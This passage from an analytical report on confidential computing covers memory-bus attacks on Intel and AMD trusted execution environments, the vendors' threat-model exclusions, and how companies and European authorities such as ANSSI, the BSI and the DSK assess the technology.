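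On the Intel machine, they extracted a key on which attestation for both SGX and TDX depends. Intel's attestation service rated the machine as fully up to date at the time. With this key, the researchers could sign reports for software running outside any TEE. The attack therefore affects more than the server with the device in it, because a customer anywhere could receive a valid report from a machine without TEE protection.

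Chuang and colleagues then tried the attack on real applications. They showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, an Ethereum blockchain system that handles millions of dollars a month, could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which made unprotected workloads on a graphics processor appear protected. They obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain network that promises private contracts, without breaking attestation.

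On AMD's processor, the researchers recovered signing keys from a routine in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though programmers had written the routine to run in constant time. Constant-time code is the same kind of precaution as the dummy addition in the consortium's advice about side channels. *TEE Anchor* traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to deterministic memory encryption, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value while the key is unchanged. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values even if every operation takes equally long.

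### The chip makers' reasons and the critics' answer

Neither company accepted the attacks as failures of its product. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. According to Hacken, Intel said in September that such attacks were outside the boundary of protection and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Intel also pointed customers to its multi-key memory encryption and to physical security.

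AMD announced no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail, the two attacks that affected it. Its notices on them, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both refer to the threat table in the 2020 white paper. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

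AMD's white paper says that memory encryption can block cold boot attacks, in which someone analyses the memory chips offline. It explains that AMD excludes attacks on the integrity of memory over a live bus because they are "very complex" and need significant local access and resources. These attacks still need that access, but the estimate of resources is out of date because the equipment now costs between 50 euros and $1,000.

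The threat table also supports AMD's position on Battering RAM better than AMD's position on TEE.fail. It has two rows for physical attacks, one for offline analysis of memory and one for active corruption of memory while the virtual machine runs. Battering RAM fits the second row, but neither row covers TEE.fail, which only monitors the bus. A careful customer could have read the table in 2020 without learning that AMD excluded passive monitoring.

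Some of the companies' other documents suggest more protection. In a white paper on memory encryption, AMD promised "strong protection" against cold boot and "DRAM interface snooping" when a system encrypts all of its memory. Intel described its Total Memory Encryption as intended to protect against certain physical attacks. Both passages concern general memory encryption, so they do not contradict the exclusions for TEEs. But both companies' TEEs rely on memory encryption, and buyers could easily assume that the TEEs offer the same protection.

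Intel had a sound engineering reason for the weakness. Its earlier SGX for personal computers resisted this class of attack by varying the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this stronger scheme when it moved SGX to servers, so that it could raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Critics reply that the exclusion removes the protection customers were paying for. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, concedes that the attacks require physical access but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues argue more narrowly that the chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres whose operator provides physical security, while many applications use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks, for example, admit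 any machine that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it.

Attestation does not help a customer tell these situations apart. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestation evidence contains no information about who operates the machine, so a remote user cannot judge the risk of a physical attack.

The consortium's list differs from what the vendors promise. The consortium counts bus monitoring as in scope, but Intel and AMD do not protect against it. It would be hard for a vendor to sustain the argument that an interposer is a "sophisticated" attack because it involves invasive access. The consortium's examples of sophisticated attacks are chip scraping and electron microscopes, and nobody can monitor a memory bus without attaching something to it. The grey areas give vendors a better argument, especially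 about Battering RAM, which manipulates memory. But WireTap and TEE.fail breach confidentiality by observation, which is what the in-scope entry describes.

The result of the consortium's own test of economic viability depends on where the machine is and what its operator stands to gain. In a large provider's data centre, the price of the device is the smallest obstacle. An employee would also have to get past guards and cameras, open the right server and risk prosecution. For an operator who keeps the machine at home and stands to gain from BuilderNet's trades, the $1,000 device is a small investment.

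### Hardware and scope in 2026

The consortium does not appear to have published a statement on the three attacks, apart from a general remark about physical security that its technical council made in November 2025. The lists in the technical paper are unchanged.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of current processors through a microcode update. They expect interposers to remain a viable attack for the foreseeable future. *TEE Anchor* also describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026.

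In a technical paper revised in April, Intel (2026) describes an optional integrity mode that some of its chips support. The processor stores a 28- or 29-bit code (the paper gives both figures) with each line of memory and checks the code when it reads the line, so it can detect data that someone has altered in memory or on the bus. Because the code takes up space otherwise used for error correction, turning on the mode makes the memory less reliable.

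This mode would not prevent the passive reading in WireTap and TEE.fail, and it seems not to prevent replay either. Intel calculates the code from the encrypted data, its address, some status bits and a key, none of which shows when the data was written. If an attacker puts an old line of memory back at the same address with its old code, it should therefore pass the check as long as the key hasn't changed.

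Chuang and colleagues report that, since they disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain projects that use TEEs have begun to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or to accept only particular processors known to be in one. Both methods make the attack harder by requiring users to trust whoever runs the facility.

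## Who has adopted the definition, and with what reservations?

Some organisations quote the consortium's definition, and many more describe confidential computing in their own, similar words. Using either wording does not mean that an organisation considers the technology sufficient protection. French and German authorities recommend it as an extra layer of security but do not accept that it keeps data secret from a hostile cloud provider.

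### Cloud and technology companies

Microsoft has adopted the definition most directly. It quotes the current wording, including "attested", in the documentation for its cloud service, Azure, and says that it bases Azure's trusted execution environments (TEEs) on the definition. This endorsement is hardly independent, since Microsoft co-founded the consortium and has chaired both its governing body and its Technical Advisory Council.

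Microsoft also promises more than the consortium's technical paper does. It says that when customers enable and properly configure Azure confidential computing, Microsoft "can't access unencrypted customer data". The technical paper offers only "a level of assurance" and aims to make attacks uneconomical. Microsoft's promise is plausible for an administrator working through software, but too strong for someone who can open the server. *Confidential Computing: A Security Overview and Future Research Directions* (Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Azure offered confidential virtual machines on Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors. Intel's notice on the TEE.fail attack lists that generation.

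Red Hat, another founding member, uses looser language. Its *Confidential computing primer* introduces confidential computing as "a set of technologies designed to protect data in use", for example through memory encryption. That description includes neither a TEE nor attestation, although Red Hat later explains that all four of its use cases (confidential virtual machines, workloads, containers and clusters) rely on attestation.

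Cisco's *Confidential Computing Overview White Paper* is closer to the consortium's wording, since it describes TEEs in processors and graphics chips and an "attestable" environment. But Cisco's list of supported technologies includes Arm's TrustZone, which the French agency ANSSI leaves out of its analysis because, ANSSI says, TrustZone does not provide measurement and remote attestation of the code it runs. If ANSSI is right, TrustZone is a TEE, but computing in it has not met the consortium's definition since the 2022 amendment. Buyers therefore cannot assume that everything on a vendor's list meets the definition.

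Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are harder to classify. They run on Nitro, Amazon's proprietary virtualisation system, and let customers isolate a sensitive component, such as a key management system, from the rest of a rented virtual server. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in its technology brief *Confidential computing*, describes them as in line with confidential computing principles. The consortium excludes environments whose root of trust consists only of software, so whether the enclaves fit its definition depends on how far their isolation and attestation rest on hardware.

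Even if Nitro Enclaves fit the definition, the customer has to trust Amazon as both the supplier of the isolation and the operator of the cloud. With an Intel or AMD TEE, different companies have these roles. Microsoft advertises this separation, saying that the cloud provider does not control Azure's hardware root of trust. The consortium's definition does not require the separation, because a TEE *may* treat the cloud provider as unauthorised but does not have to. Nitro Enclaves could therefore meet the definition without giving customers the benefit that many of them want most. Amazon also offers virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, as does Google, according to Bertani and colleagues.

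Forecasts of the market's growth vary too much to show how widely customers will use confidential computing. Cyberus Technology, a software company in the field, cites estimates of annual growth from just over 25% to 63%. Over five years, the lowest rate would triple the market and the highest would multiply it by more than eleven. Cyberus also cites a prediction by the research firm Gartner that confidential computing will secure 75% of workloads in untrusted infrastructure by 2029. These forecasts don't estimate how many customers will check the attestation evidence.

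### Researchers and standards bodies

Academic researchers have adopted the consortium's threat model as well as its definition. Bertani and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Milano and the chip maker Micron, repeat the consortium's goal of making attacks uneconomical, its classes of attack and its three properties of a TEE.

The survey departs from the consortium on side channels. Because the consortium divides responsibility for preventing them among several parties, the survey concludes that the consortium considers them out of scope. This reading simplifies the threat model, but it leaves out that someone still has to prevent these leaks for the protection to work.

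The survey also compares what the vendors themselves cover. These are some of its entries for Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV, Arm's CCA and IBM's PEF:

| Threat | TDX | SEV | CCA | PEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old memory contents | Not specified | Covered | Depends on implementation | Not specified |
| Corruption of data in a running machine | Covered | Covered | Depends on implementation | Covered |
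| Cold extraction from memory chips | Covered | Not covered | Depends on implementation | Not covered |
| Architectural side channels | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

The consortium counts cold extraction among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address, yet the survey lists only TDX as covering it. The entry for AMD is questionable because, according to AMD's white paper, memory encryption can block cold boot attacks. The other differences still show that products sold under the same definition do not offer the same protection.

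A formal standard may eventually give the term a second definition. In April 2026, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2026) registered a draft called *Confidential computing — Part 1: Overview and concepts*, for organisations that develop, implement or use the technology. The German standards institute DIN gave the public until 3 September to comment on the draft.

The consortium has also tried to influence how other internet bodies talk about attestation. On 25 September 2023, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the architecture of internet protocols, issued a statement on the risks of attestation on the open internet. The board accepted attestation for services that deliberately restrict access, but called it "not appropriate for openly accessible services". It also advised against attesting that a visitor uses a specific piece of software, because it wanted the internet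 to stay open to people using any software that follows the protocol.

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023) asked the board to amend the statement in a response that the consortium's technical council approved on 2 November. The consortium believed that the board was reacting to Web Environment Integrity, a proposal to let websites check visitors' browsers and devices, but that the board's advice was broad enough to discourage useful kinds of attestation. These uses included detecting unpatched software, protecting workloads from malware, and confirming that a program used for joint data analysis is the one someone has examined for its effect on privacy.

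The consortium mainly argued that attestation is a mechanism, and that only particular policies for using it are harmful. A bank's customer can use signed evidence to check a cloud server, and a website can use similar evidence to turn away an unusual browser. The consortium is right that checking a cloud server this way does not threaten an open internet, but the board was concerned about services that can refuse people who don't comply. Separating mechanism from policy does not stop those services from choosing restrictive policies. The consortium acknowledged that some appraisal policies could damage the board's goals, and invited discussion of which ones.

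### Swiss and German authorities

Switzerland's cyber security centre is the most favourable of the European authorities considered here. In its brief, revised in May 2025, the centre credits the idea of confidential computing to "an industry consortium" and finds no technical security reason to avoid it. It recommends the technology for security-critical applications wherever possible and economically feasible. It considers fully homomorphic encryption the likely long-term answer, but still too inefficient for general use.

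The Swiss centre cautions that customers have to trust the maker of the TEE and that a cloud provider could in theory collude with that maker, although the centre thinks this would be extremely difficult to do, let alone keep secret. It describes many known attacks as still theoretical and names timing-based side channels as the most relevant threat.

The centre goes too far in arguing that a cloud provider cannot reach the data or compromise the code, and so is not responsible if somebody does. That argument depends on the hardware working perfectly, as the centre acknowledges elsewhere in the brief. The cheap memory-bus attacks that researchers published later that year need physical access, which the provider controls.

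Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, meeting as the DSK conference, were much more sceptical a month later. Their resolution, *Confidential Cloud Computing* (2025), begins by noting that suppliers use "confidential computing" for different things, including encrypting memory and merely restricting access to reserved areas of it. The consortium wrote its definition to prevent this confusion, but the definition is partly responsible for it, because a TEE may protect data by either method. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the label alone which method a product uses.

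The DSK's main objection is that the underlying technologies came especially from situations in which customers sharing a machine need protection from each other, while keeping data secret from the operator is a much stronger requirement. The operator has physical access and many opportunities to manipulate hardware and software, and can still delete the data or switch off the service. The DSK therefore rejects the claim that control over the processing passes entirely to the customer.

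The DSK says that for data to be truly secret from the operator, it must be encrypted at all times with a key that the operator can neither learn nor use. The operator must also show that it can never interfere with the encryption, for instance by replacing the customer's key with its own. The DSK warns in particular that if the system changes keys when data moves from storage into use, it may briefly leave the data unencrypted.

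Customers may not be able to check any of this, because although the hardware can attest that an operation runs in a confidential environment, developers usually have to adapt the application before its users can see that evidence. The DSK nevertheless recommends confidential computing as a layer of defence against other customers and individual insiders. It tells organisations to assume that the operator can access the data, to check advertising claims against a specific attacker model, and to document their conclusions.

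The German cybersecurity agency BSI has since made confidential computing part of C5:2026, its catalogue of audit criteria for cloud providers, published on 7 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026) describes the catalogue as non-binding, but heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that digital services in German healthcare need a C5 attestation, here meaning an auditor's report, and that banks and government agencies often treat C5 as decisive. The new criteria apply to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

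The security consultancy KolTEQ summarises the two relevant criteria in *Is Kubernetes ready for BSI C5:2026?* (2026). They resemble the consortium's definition in requiring hardware-based TEEs or enclaves and remote attestation, but add operational duties such as updating the trusted computing base (TCB), monitoring and penetration testing. Providers must have technical safeguards that prevent them from accessing customers' data and keys, and must give customers an interface for verifying the TEE's identity, its measured state and the code it runs.

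The BSI also grades attestation, from weak when the provider manages it to very strong when the customer verifies it in a fully trusted environment. These grades are more useful to a buyer than the consortium's single word "attested", which covers both cases, and they give auditors something specific to examine. But an auditor can confirm that a provider has safeguards without establishing that they would stop the provider's own technicians, so the criteria do not resolve the DSK's objection.

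### ANSSI's position

The French agency ANSSI makes the most detailed case for caution in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing*, dated 1 October 2025 and published on 17 October. The paper names the same three properties as the consortium, but none of its 20 references is to the consortium. ANSSI traces TEEs to a 2006 mobile industry standard and to later specifications by the standards organisation GlobalPlatform.

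It also judges the technology against named attackers:

| Attacker | What they can do | ANSSI's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Exploit side channels or escape from their own virtual machine | Ordinary isolation should be adequate; a confidential virtual machine adds a useful layer |
| A malicious administrator | Change workloads before they start, and read or write their memory | Confidential computing is the only hardware-based protection on the market, but it needs full attestation and hardened software |
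| Someone with physical access | Read and write memory, and tap the connections between components | Vendors exclude this attacker; use a trusted provider or physically protected hardware |
| The chip maker or someone in its supply chain | Copy the private keys stored in the hardware | Vendors exclude this attacker too |

ANSSI calls protection from an untrusted hypervisor the "core value proposition" of confidential computing, but concludes that the technology is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. This is because the protection depends on two conditions that cloud customers can rarely meet.

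One condition is that the customer attests everything in the trusted computing base. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the host copies the customer's image into memory and the hardware records a hash of it, a short value that changes if the contents change. The hash does not cover any memory the host adds later. The usual remedy is a trusted boot chain, in which each piece of software, starting with the hashed code, checks the next before running it, up to the application.

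ANSSI says customers cannot attest this whole chain on current cloud offerings for confidential virtual machines. Providers often don't release the firmware that starts the machine for review, or don't let customers add their own certificate to it. Customers cannot always sign the bootloader or kernel themselves. Measurements of the later steps go into a virtual TPM, whose code is also unavailable for review. Some providers run this TPM outside the protected machine, next to the hypervisor. The checks usually stop once the kernel has started, before the customer's application runs. A rogue administrator could use any of these gaps to insert code.

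This criticism applies more to the clouds than to the chips. Customers who rent or own a whole physical server can already close the gaps, though ANSSI says this takes expert knowledge. Small process-based enclaves also do better, and some cloud offerings give customers full control of the code inside them. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that confidential virtual machines are falling short in the public cloud.

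The other condition is that the software inside does not trust the host. An ordinary operating system trusts its hardware and accepts what devices send it. In a confidential virtual machine, the hypervisor controls those devices, and researchers have used unexpected interrupts from it to change what a protected program does. Existing software therefore needs hardening against its host, even though one attraction of these machines is that customers can move applications into them unchanged.

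The protection weakens further when customers combine virtual machines with the provider's databases, identity checks and key management, as they typically do. Once those services handle the data, the customer has to trust the provider's entire environment again, and ANSSI considers most advantages of confidential computing lost. It also sees little benefit in "confidential services" that the provider runs inside its own TEEs, because customers can never meaningfully attest them.

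A key service outside the provider's control would help, but the whole system would then stop if the key service, the cloud or the link between them failed. Customers who bring their own keys to the provider's key service still have to trust the provider to use them as promised. ANSSI also encourages suppliers to adopt open protocols such as RA-TLS to connect attestation to encrypted connections. That advice needs care, given the diversion and relay attacks on such protocols.

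Buyers cannot rely on a certificate for secure remote execution. ANSSI has certified several TEEs under profiles from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, but none of those TEEs allowed secure remote execution. Each profile sets out the requirements for one type of product, and when ANSSI wrote its paper, no profile covered that function. Trust in the chips therefore depends on the vendors' documentation and on outside researchers looking for flaws.

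ANSSI still tells cloud customers to enable confidential virtual machines where they are available. Even without attestation, these machines make it harder for an administrator to read memory directly or for another customer to exploit a side channel. But ANSSI says customers who consider their provider potentially hostile should move to one they trust, or to dedicated hardware in premises with controlled access. The agency asks providers to publish the firmware, let customers modify it or reproduce it from source, and support attestation all the way to the application.

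### Digital sovereignty

ANSSI also rejects confidential computing as a substitute for legal independence. SecNumCloud is its set of requirements for cloud providers that handle sensitive data, and section 19.6 of version 3.2 covers protection against laws from outside the European Union. ANSSI finds that confidential computing alone is not enough to meet that section, so a foreign-owned provider cannot comply merely by encrypting its customers' memory.

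This conclusion conflicts with how others promote the technology in Europe. The German industry association EuroCloud titled its January 2025 paper *Confidential Computing: Secure and Sovereign in the Cloud*, and the Swiss centre calls the technology a valuable contribution to digital sovereignty. SC Media reports that supporters of confidential computing present it as key to Europe's plans for sovereign clouds.

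In *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty*, slides used at an IETF meeting in July, Sardar (2026) proposed a research group on this question. Sardar argues that Europe cannot be sovereign while it relies on chip makers elsewhere, whose supply chains an attacker could compromise. Sardar argues that the United States, which has the chip makers, is not sovereign either, because an attacker can relay a connection to a machine anywhere in the world. Better protocols could fix the relay problem but would not change Europe's reliance on foreign chips.
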